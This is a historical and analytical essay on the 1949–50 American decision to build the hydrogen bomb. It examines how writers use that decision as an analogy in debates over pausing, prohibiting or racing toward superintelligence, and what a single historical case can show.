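# The hydrogen bomb decision as an analogy in debates over restraining superintelligence

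## The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would keep working towards a hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Three months earlier the government's senior scientific advisers on atomic weapons had recommended against an all-out effort to build it. The episode now serves as an analogy in debates about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. People who want governments to hold back from building such a system cite the advisers, who recognised a danger before it existed. People who think holding back is naive cite Truman's reasoning and the Soviet Union, which had its own hydrogen bomb within six years. Both readings depend on what the advisers proposed and what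 Truman ordered, and some of the most often repeated details are wrong.

### Fission, fusion and the Super

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons). A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse, mainly those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In 1949 American officials called this weapon "the Super". Nobody had built one or had a design that was sure to work.

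The Super differed from fission bombs in its main fuel, deuterium. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), David Lilienthal explained to Truman that deuterium is cheap and that, once a fission bomb has ignited some of it, adding more makes a bigger explosion. Lilienthal chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had owned and run American nuclear weapons development since 1947. He and his fellow commissioners estimated that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The upper figure is about 15 megatons.

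The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy gives 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area, and a hundredfold increase gives a little over 20 times. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) summarises a letter in which the physicist Lee DuBridge, one of the advisers, used this rule. The practical limit on a bomb's size was the weight a bomber could carry, though a ship could bring a much heavier bomb into a harbour.

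### The Soviet test and the call for a crash programme

Physicists in the wartime bomb project began discussing a hydrogen bomb in 1942, but the project's leaders gave it a low priority because the fission bomb had to come first. Work nearly stopped after the war. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most constant advocate, later estimated that three senior physicists had spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. The General Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of senior scientists and engineers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, had accepted this slow pace since early 1947.

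On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first fission bomb. An American plane over the North Pacific picked up the radioactive debris, and Truman told the public on 23 September. The timing should not have surprised anyone. Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, pointed out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists had guessed in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and that the first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. But many officials had forgotten the estimates or had never heard them, so the test shocked them, and they thought it required a response.

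On 5 October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, proposed an intensive effort on the Super, with a commitment of talent and money comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic weapon. The literature on the episode calls this a "crash programme", meaning an all-out effort with priority over other work, as opposed to continued research. Teller at Los Alamos and Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez at Berkeley soon pressed for the same thing, and found a powerful ally in Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Lawrence and Alvarez told McMahon that the Soviets might already be ahead. They had no direct evidence, but they reasoned that a country unable to match American output of fission bombs had every incentive to pursue fusion first, and pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was an expert on the light elements.

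The pressure led the General Advisory Committee to hold a special meeting in Washington on 28–30 October. The Commission had sent it a list of practical questions, including whether to concentrate on more and better fission bombs instead, whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether one Super would be worth two existing weapons, or five, or fifty. Eight of the nine members attended; the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. They heard from the diplomat George Kennan, the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber, and the military, whose most senior officer, General Omar Bradley, thought the weapon's chief value would be "psychological".

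Several members of the committee changed their minds that autumn. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, but nine days later he signed a statement that nobody should ever produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi seem to have favoured going ahead on the Saturday and opposed it on the Sunday. Galison and Bernstein attribute much of this change to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who was against the Super from the start. The committee's advice came from a rushed weekend as well as several years' acquaintance with the subject.

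### What the advisers recommended

Later retellings tend to omit the opening part of the General Advisory Committee's (1949) report to Lilienthal, which shows that the members wanted more nuclear weapons. They were dissatisfied with how much fissionable material the country was producing. They asked for urgent studies of new plants and advised the Commission not to dismiss projects merely because they were expensive. They also asked for a greater effort on atomic bombs for battlefield use and recommended a new reactor project to supply neutrons, which the Commission could use to make several nuclear materials.

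The members agreed only in part about the Super. None would endorse developing it with high priority. All of them hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid the weapon, and all thought an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. They had doubts about the design but thought a concerted attack on the problem had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years." They also wanted the government to declassify enough information for the president to state the policy publicly, explain what the weapon would do, and say that it had no known civilian use.

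The committee members disagreed about how binding the refusal should be, and they attached two signed statements to the report. Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley signed the majority annex, which called for an unqualified commitment not to develop the Super, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, the large American stock of fission bombs would allow a comparable reprisal, so the United States could do without it. They also hoped that the American example would put some limit on the totality of war.

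Fermi and Rabi signed the minority annex. Their moral language was, if anything, stronger than the majority's, but they tied the American refusal to an invitation to other nations to join in a pledge. How closely they tied the two is debatable. They proposed that Truman declare the weapon wrong and "at the same time" invite others to renounce it, but they did not explicitly make the refusal conditional on the response. In the body of the report, the committee wrote that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response, and Lilienthal and his colleagues passed this firmer version on to Truman. York, reading the annex years later, called the refusal and the invitation loosely coupled.

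The Commission was also divided when it reported to Truman on 9 November. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super "at this time", and Smyth added that the government should review the decision early if new negotiations on international control failed. Gordon Dean and Strauss disagreed, though even they wanted a secret approach to Moscow about controlling weapons of mass destruction before the work went ahead.

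### The case for building

Every version of the case for building the hydrogen bomb rested on the belief that the Soviet Union would build it regardless. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to possess a thermonuclear weapon when the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing one. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, thought that the weapon was feasible and that the Soviets were capable of building it, and doubted that "a government of atheists" would give it up on moral grounds. Senator McMahon, in his letter to President Truman of November 1949, engaged most closely with the advisers' reasoning, which he thought was contradictory. He argued that there was no reason to single out the Super if it could do no more than the existing stockpile, and that its military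 role had to be decisive if it belonged to a new order of destructiveness. He calculated that it would take about 143 fission bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might, and he saw no moral difference between one great explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage. He also argued that an attacker with half a dozen Supers could use them on the largest industrial areas and keep the fission bombs for airfields, which would cripple the other side's ability to retaliate.

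McMahon's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a weapon can add little against military targets and still be far worse for the people of a large city. DuBridge also disputed the arithmetic. He wrote in December that about thirty fission bombs would do the Super's work on any realistic target, and that each Super would use fissionable material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight fission bombs. Allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed, which he did not consider revolutionary.

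### Truman's two orders

Truman gave the question to a committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal. Johnson supported the Super and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view would decide the matter. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer but was not persuaded, and asked an associate how one could get "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The committee met only twice, on 22 December and 31 January. Between the meetings, the Joint Chiefs submitted a longer paper, and by 19 January Truman had let Acheson know that he found it convincing.

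McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, recounted what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Directly after its second meeting, the committee took a two-page recommendation to the White House, where it met with Truman for seven minutes. Lilienthal, who had reluctantly agreed to the recommendation, began to explain his regrets, but Truman cut him short. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. The exchange comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson.

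On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered a serious attempt to learn whether a hydrogen bomb would work, but neither approved nor ruled out production, a narrower decision than the headlines suggested. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, said that he had directed the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. In a private letter to Lilienthal of the same date, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*, he directed the Commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department. Acheson had wanted the committee to recommend explicitly that Truman put off any decision about production, but dropped the passage when Johnson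 objected.

On 10 March 1950, Truman secretly gave a second order, approving preparations to produce the weapon in quantity without waiting for scientists to establish that they could build one. Since his first order, a new military study had given a bleak picture of what a bombing campaign with fission weapons could achieve. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos and attended its 1946 conference on the Super, had also confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

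Fuchs signed his confession a few days before the January announcement, but Galison and Bernstein found no contemporary evidence that Truman knew of it until the day after the announcement. Some accounts nevertheless say that Fuchs prompted the announcement. His influence on the March order is much clearer, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) treats it as definite. Accounts that say Truman ordered a crash programme in January 1950 confuse the two orders. The difference matters for an analogy because the January order left room for a feasibility study followed by a second decision, an option that lasted less than six weeks.

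In a Gallup poll taken at the time, 73 per cent of respondents approved of the announcement and 18 per cent did not. But about half of them would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March that share had risen to 68 per cent. Most of them expected the attempt to fail.

### The first thermonuclear tests

The design that the advisers had in front of them in 1949 was not the one that worked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable arrangement in 1951, in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. The tests that followed, with yields from York's article, were these:

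| Date | Country | Test | Yield | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First large fusion explosion; an experimental device with liquid deuterium as fuel |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" (American name) | A few hundred kilotons | A large fission charge igniting a small amount of fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Solid fuel; readily adaptable for delivery by aircraft |
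| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | First Soviet device on the Teller–Ulam principle or something like it |

York's article has the last test on 23 November; the usual date is the 22nd.

The Soviets are often said to have been only nine months behind the United States in building a hydrogen bomb. That is true if the device they tested in August 1953 counts as one. York argued that it should not, because most of its energy came from fission and its design could not grow to an arbitrary size. It was probably less powerful than King, a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb that the United States had tested in November 1952. By York's definition, the gap was three years. Strauss preferred the shorter figure and concluded from it that Truman had acted just in time. Neither figure shows how the Soviet programme would have developed without an American one.

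### What the episode does not contain

The advisers supported some research into fusion weapons, although writers on both sides of the AI debate sometimes describe them as having tried to shut it down. In their report they were "strongly" in favour of the booster programme, subject to a test due in 1951. A booster is a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel in it, which releases neutrons that split more of the uranium or plutonium and so make the bomb more efficient. Los Alamos tested the principle in 1951, under plans that predated the Soviet bomb. The physics of fusion explosions was going to advance with or without the Super, and York concluded that the committee objected only to that one use of it.

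The six advisers in the majority wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", so it is also wrong to read their advice as a mild request to go more slowly, as some readers do. They asked the Commission to make sure its contractors understood that the new reactors were not a step towards such a bomb. This was a retreat from the slow programme that the same committee had accepted since 1947. The Pentagon's Robert LeBaron complained that a programme had existed all along, and that the advisers suddenly said no when someone proposed to speed it up.

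Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tried restraint with the hydrogen bomb, in the sense of deciding not to build it, or to delay it, when they could have tried to build it. The United States went ahead, the Soviet Union started a high-priority programme at about the same time, and Bundy found no sign that either government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. Counting the episode as a failed experiment in restraint is therefore a common error. Because neither side held back, there are only reconstructions of whether restraint would have worked or the other side would have taken advantage, and they differ. York drew up imaginary timelines in which the United States followed the majority's advice, and judged the risk small even in the worst plausible one. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but still thought Truman was right on the choice before him, because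 no president could have survived politically if the Soviets had appeared to break through first.

### What restraining superintelligence means

In the debates of the 2020s, the word covers several proposals. One is a pause, in which some kind of work stops for a period and is expected to resume. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months.

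A prohibition that lasts until certain conditions are met goes further, because it has no end date. The best-known example is the Superintelligence Statement, which the same institute published in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. They did not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or how governments would enforce the ban in the meantime.

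The third form is a treaty, in which states accept a common limit and a way to check that the others are keeping to it. The limit might apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A treaty could implement either a pause or a prohibition, so the three forms can overlap.

Restraint can also be unilateral or conditional on what a rival does, and the 1949 annexes are fairly clear examples of each. The six signatories of the majority annex wanted the United States to renounce the Super unilaterally and without conditions. In the minority annex, Fermi and Rabi wanted a renunciation that others would join. The minority annex is the closer precedent for both the 2023 open letter, which was an appeal to every laboratory at once, and the 2025 statement, whose signatories did not ask any one country to stop while its rivals carried on.

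## Who compares superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, and what they conclude

Writers who compare AI to the hydrogen bomb seldom explain how the history supports their recommendations. The link is a claim that AI resembles the bomb in some particular respect. To find that claim, a reader can identify which event the writer means by "the bomb" (the fission bomb of 1945, the hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–50 or the whole arms race) and what action the writer recommends, then work out what would have to be true for the event to support the action.

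### Writers who name the hydrogen bomb

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts made the comparison in 2023, in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*. He wrote that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's warnings and "kicked off a vast cold war arms race by developing hydrogen bombs", but he did not mention the General Advisory Committee or its recommendation. He inferred that AI companies and governments are at the start of a similar race and can still avoid it. He called for cooperation with adversaries as well as allies, and for regulation through his own bills in Congress, including one on children's online privacy and one to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. None of those bills would stop anyone from building superintelligence, so a reader who uses Markey's account of the hydrogen bomb to support a ban is drawing a different conclusion from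 his.

Markey also compressed the history a little, writing as if the country castigated Oppenheimer and then built the weapon. The government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, more than four years after Truman's first order. Markey's claim that the United States "fired the starting gun" implies that the Soviet Union would not have started otherwise, which nobody has shown.

Nathan Gardels drew a different lesson from Oppenheimer. His essay *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* (2023), published in Noema, the magazine he edits, began with the film director Christopher Nolan's use of "Oppenheimer moment" for AI scientists' fear of what they were creating. Gardels then turned to "the other Oppenheimer moment", when the government punished Oppenheimer for opposing the hydrogen bomb and for wanting to work with other nations, including adversaries, on controlling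 nuclear weapons. He worried that the same would happen to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just told AI scientists in Beijing that controlling advanced systems would take the best minds from around the world. Gardels wanted the United States and China to deal with each other directly, and feared that hostility to China would silence the people who recommended it. His argument would hold even if Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers had been wrong about the hydrogen bomb. The comparison is loose, though, because Altman ran a company that was building advanced AI, while Oppenheimer in 1949 advised against building the bomb.

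A 2023 article in The Atlantic also mentions Oppenheimer's public concerns about the hydrogen bomb, but its model is the larger group of nuclear scientists who campaigned for limits after the war. It concludes that people who bring a revolutionary technology into the world have a responsibility to help set limits on it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence to be to artificial general intelligence (AGI) what the hydrogen bomb was to the fission bomb. AGI here means AI about as capable as a human expert. He made the comparison under the heading "The Bomb and The Super" in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). At Hiroshima, one fission bomb did what had taken hundreds of bombers over Tokyo. Seven years later, the hydrogen bomb multiplied the yield about a thousandfold. Aschenbrenner called the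 fission bomb "a more efficient bombing campaign" and the hydrogen bomb, or Super, "a country-annihilating device".

Aschenbrenner expected a second step because AGI would automate AI research. Better algorithms had been making training more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. He estimated that the computers available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Because these automated researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments, he expected progress to speed up less than in proportion to their number, but still by at least ten times, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

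Aschenbrenner thought the strongest objection came from his friend James Bradbury, who pointed out that tens of thousands of academic researchers already contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, apparently because they lack computing power. If that is the reason, adding researchers would not help much. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on other problems and did not know what the laboratories knew.

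The nuclear half of the comparison is somewhat exaggerated. The 1952 Mike test released about 670 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, which by the two-thirds rule means about 76 times the area of destruction. One such bomb could destroy a very large city, but destroying a large country would take an arsenal. People also needed seven years after the atomic bomb to invent the hydrogen bomb, with Truman's decision in the middle. In Aschenbrenner's account, the first AI technology does most of the work of inventing the second, perhaps within a year. If he is right, a government would have much less time than Truman had to decide whether to proceed.

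Aschenbrenner's passage is about the power of the Super. It does not discuss the advisers or Truman's order, so it gives no evidence about whether restraint would have worked in 1950. *Situational Awareness* as a whole favors going ahead. A reply to it, *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, describes Aschenbrenner as arguing for faster development so that the United States gets there before China.

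### Writers who mean the bomb in general

Several texts from 2025 and 2026 use words that suggest the hydrogen bomb decision but concern other events. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people at AI laboratories keep building something that they think might destroy civilisation, and quotes a 1940 memorandum about a "super-bomb" by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. That bomb was a fission bomb. Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opens with Truman brushing off Oppenheimer's remorse after Hiroshima, as Nolan's film shows it. Klare (2025), writing in The Nation, uses "Oppenheimer moment" for the summer of 1945, when the leaders at Los Alamos sped up work on the fission bomb although Germany had already surrendered. Klare presents Oppenheimer as the official who went ahead regardless, almost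 the reverse of his role in Markey's account.

People who want to build advanced AI and people who urge caution both invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the fission bomb. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Gibbons thinks such analogies are steering policy off course and wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers. On the side of caution, NYU Stern's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026) likens the alarm of AI scientists to that of the project's scientists, and Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the project that scientists have influence and a responsibility to use it. Galloway (2026),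 in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons.

Others draw on the four years in which only the United States had the bomb. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the American lead in AI resembles the monopoly of August 1945 to August 1949. He infers that China might act before the lead grows, for instance by taking control of the shipping lanes around Taiwan, where a single company makes nearly all the most advanced chips. He recommends an arms control agreement. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the same monopoly brought influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. Both comparisons stop just before the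 hydrogen bomb debate, and what happened next is awkward for Ferguson's. The United States responded to the end of its monopoly by developing the hydrogen bomb, and the arms control he admires came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The choice of event affects the argument. Britain had no bomb in 1940 with which to answer a German one, whereas the United States had a stockpile of atomic bombs in 1949, and the advisers' case depended on it. A writer who moves from one event to the other without saying so may be relying on a premise that was true only in 1940.

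### Argument 1: the advisers were right, so heed today's warnings

Four arguments about superintelligence can use the hydrogen bomb decision. Few writers state any of them in full, so what follows is a reconstruction, with each premise marked as a claim about history or about AI. Markey's article is close to this one:

1. Historical: the government's best-informed advisers warned against building the hydrogen bomb.
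2. Historical: they were right.
3. Historical: Truman overruled them, and a dangerous arms race followed.
4. AI: the scientists who now warn about superintelligence are as well placed to judge it as the advisers were to judge the bomb.

Conclusion: governments should heed the scientists' warnings and hold back.

The second premise has some good support. *Scientific American* introduced York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by calling the committee's opposition "basically correct". But the advisers made several claims, and some could be right while others are wrong. York's hypothetical timelines support their view that the United States would be safe without the weapon. The advisers also hoped that an American refusal would set an example. Arguments for restraint usually depend on that claim, but no government tested it.

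The fourth premise is harder to support than the analogy makes it seem. The General Advisory Committee was a single official body with access to the secret facts, and all the members present opposed a crash programme. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree in public. Gardels quotes a group that considers extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario"; its members include Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and researchers from a Quebec AI institute. Anyone who cites the 1949 committee as a precedent has to explain which of today's experts correspond to it, and why.

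### Argument 2: the rival was building it anyway, so restraint is futile

1. Historical: the Soviet Union was going to build a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did.
2. Historical: the United States would have been in serious danger without one.
3. AI: a rival, usually China, will build superintelligence whatever the United States does.
4. AI: a country without superintelligence would be at the mercy of a country with it.

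Conclusion: restraint would achieve nothing except defeat, so the United States should go ahead.

The hydrogen bomb's advocates argued the same way in 1949. According to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, they held that Soviet success was "only a matter of time", and that giving up the weapon would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Their opponents answered that no one else could be persuaded to refuse the weapon unless the United States did.

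Tallarita distinguishes this argument from a similar one about inevitability, which says there is no point in asking whether to build a technology that is bound to appear. That argument doesn't require an enemy, whereas the argument from the enemy gives a reason to build only if the enemy is building too. Frisch and Peierls thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing a fission bomb, and advised Britain to prepare a counter-threat. Germany never came close to building a bomb. Less than ten years later, in 1949, Lawrence and Alvarez made much the same guess about a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. They had no direct evidence either, but they were right, and the Soviet Union did build the weapon.

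*Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* disputes the third premise in the case of AI, citing what it calls tentative evidence that China is concerned about safety, is open to cooperation and shows no state-led urgency to overtake the United States. The fourth premise often rests on a claim that a country that lost its lead could never regain it.

Even if a rival is certain to build the weapon, restraint is not necessarily futile. It cannot achieve a world without the weapon, but it may still leave the country safe, and the majority of the advisers in 1949 were relying on the fission stockpile for that. Someone who uses this precedent to argue for unilateral restraint on superintelligence has to identify something comparable that a country could rely on if it held back, and someone who argues for racing has to show that nothing comparable exists.

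### Argument 3: the second step matters more than the first

1. Historical: the fission bomb was a great advance, and the hydrogen bomb a few years later was at least as great a change.
2. Historical: people paid too much attention to the first step and too little to the second.
3. AI: human-level AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which will be more powerful by a comparable margin.

Conclusion: policy should concentrate on the second step, either to prepare for it or to prevent it.

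Comparing superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, and earlier AI to the atomic bomb, does not settle whether to build superintelligence or prohibit it. Aschenbrenner thinks the second step is the important one and wants the United States to take it first. The 2025 Superintelligence Statement also singles out the second step, but calls for prohibiting it. The people who first made this kind of argument, the majority of the General Advisory Committee in 1949, also favored prevention. They thought the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, was "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb", and they wanted more fission bombs but no Super.

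The argument is also open to McMahon's objection that one enormous explosion is no worse than many smaller ones that do the same damage, which would make the Super only a cheaper way to cause that damage. Applied to AI, the objection would be that superintelligence provides more of what human-level AI already provides, and that a line between them is arbitrary. The answer in 1949 was that the new bomb's power had no natural upper limit. Aschenbrenner's answer for AI is that systems that improve themselves would soon do things that no number of human experts could do. His answer depends on the third premise, which is a forecast.

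One author, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts the nuclear analogy in part but warns that it may lead people to overestimate how soon superintelligence would have its effects. The atomic bomb's effects were immediately visible at Hiroshima, whereas electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and countries gained from them according to how well they used them. If superintelligence is more like electricity or the internet, the second step might matter a great deal and still leave time to react.

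### Argument 4: a few people decided in secret, so decide differently now

1. Historical: a small group of officials and scientists settled the hydrogen bomb question in secret.
2. Historical: the secrecy was wrong, or made the decision worse.
3. AI: a small group of company heads and officials is making an equally important choice with little public control.

Conclusion: the public and its representatives should have a real part in the decision on superintelligence.

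The first premise is mostly true. The Atomic Energy Commission normally took responsibility for new types of weapons itself, after consulting the Defense Department. In its memorandum on the Super, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Commission explained that this weapon's implications were too far-reaching for it to do so. The question therefore went to the president, but only a small group was involved. Some of the story reached the newspapers. According to Bundy in The New York Review of Books, Truman was furious with the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, whom he called "the sop sisters", and pressed for a decision before a public debate could start. He got one, and Bundy noted that there were no sermons for or against.

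A better procedure would not necessarily have led to restraint. Most Americans approved of Truman's announcement, so an open debate in early 1950 might well have produced the same order, perhaps after an attempt at talks with Moscow. The fourth argument is therefore about who should decide, and someone can accept it and still want superintelligence built.

The AI premise needs adjusting too, because a few people hold the power to decide but the technology is not very secret. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, since each of them can decide to release a system that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Her comparison is with the authority to use nuclear weapons, not the decision to develop them. But the public knows a good deal about AI, and Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of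 Americans thought it needed regulation. Americans in 1949 had no chance to object to a programme they had hardly heard of, whereas today people object and the companies carry on. Publicity alone would not solve that problem.

### What one case can prove

All four arguments draw a general lesson from one episode. A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. For example, the advisers of 1949 saw a danger before anyone had built the weapon, so it is false that scientists only recognise such dangers afterwards. A single case can also show how something came about, as with the leaks that hurried Truman's decision, but it gives very little evidence of how often things turn out that way.

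A simple calculation gives an idea of how little one case can show. Suppose someone starts with no opinion on how often governments follow advice to give up a powerful weapon, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If governments followed the advice in k out of n cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that they will follow it next time at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Before any cases, that is 1/2. In the hydrogen bomb decision, the government did not follow the advice, so the estimate drops to 1/3, which is a real change but far from proof that governments always go ahead. The episode provides no cases for estimating whether restraint works when a government tries it, since neither side held back, so that estimate stays at 1/2. The rule also assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the last, and people disagree about whether that is true of AI.

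Scholars who apply nuclear history to AI are aware of the problem. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and added others from their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, history or institutions. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations.

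Hatz sorted the 43 works into four groups: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. She never mentions the hydrogen bomb in discussing them. Most of the precedents she describes came before or after the decision to build it, including fission research before 1945, the failed American plan of 1946 for international control, Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, and the inspection agency and treaties that followed. One of the works, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), covers 1944 to 1951, which includes Truman's decision, but its subject is the attempt at international control. Her review suggests that essayists have found the decision more useful than researchers have.

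Her main finding is that the nuclear analogy can be valuable even though AI and nuclear weapons are very different. Researchers can take from it concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence, and warnings about what will not work. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took equally bold ones seriously. She argues that none of these uses requires a close resemblance, and that researchers can also learn from the differences, for example by seeing why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

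This is convincing for concepts and bold proposals, but less so for warnings. Hatz reports one lesson from the 1946 plan, that rivals will reject an agreement that locks in one country's advantage. That lesson applies to AI only if today's rivals are similar enough to the Soviet Union to react as it did. The first two arguments above have the same difficulty, because they predict the future from the past. The fourth depends less on similarity between the cases, since someone can object to secret decisions on principle.

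Hatz also repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about relying on a single case and about possible biases in the historical record. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. For the hydrogen bomb, Ord's caution matters at least as much as Zaidi and Dafoe's, because both sides' conclusions depend on what the Soviet Union would have done if Truman had refused.

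Other cases can supplement the hydrogen bomb. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has compiled a list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them promising or even inevitable. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons even after an attempt at a treaty failed. The example closest to the Super is Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, which nobody built. It would have released about 670,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and about 200 times that of the largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet one in 1961.

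Maas thinks cases in which states gave up a weapon are easy to miss. They are less well remembered than the weapons states built, and some may never have been recorded. People who do learn of an abandoned project tend to assume it could never have worked. Both tendencies make restraint look rarer than it was. Reasoning from the hydrogen bomb alone risks the same bias, since the episode is famous partly because the weapon exists.

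But the list mixes different kinds of cases, and Maas describes it as work in progress. Weavers showed no restraint in going without the flying shuttle for thousands of years, because nobody had thought of it. Other projects ended because of cost, technical doubts or quarrels between officials, and Maas identifies only a few in which worry about the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive. Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had a nuclear-armed ally that could protect or pressure them, which neither superpower had in 1949. Nobody can use the list to calculate how often states show restraint, because there is no matching list of the technologies they went ahead with.

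The list refutes the claim that states never give up a promising technology, but it is much less useful for predicting what they would do about superintelligence, as Maas recognizes. He thinks past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, with uncertain benefits and nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions missing or weaker in AI.

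## Whether decision-makers knew what they were deciding about

In 1949, officials knew what the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, was for and roughly how large its explosion would be. They did not know how to build one, and the design they had in mind was almost certainly useless. This partly answers the objection that the whole comparison fails because the bomb was a definite object and superintelligence is a vague idea. The objection has some merit, since Truman could name what he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to work on, whereas a government that banned superintelligence would struggle to say what it had banned.

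### What was known about the Super in 1949

Physicists predicted the size of the explosion accurately, years in advance. In May 1945 Oppenheimer told a government committee that a Super might have the force of 10 to 100 million tons of TNT, according to Galison and Bernstein. The Commission's 1949 estimate was lower, and the yield of the 1952 Mike test fell within its range. Physicists could make these estimates without a working design because they could calculate the energy in a kilogram of deuterium before they knew how to make it fuse.

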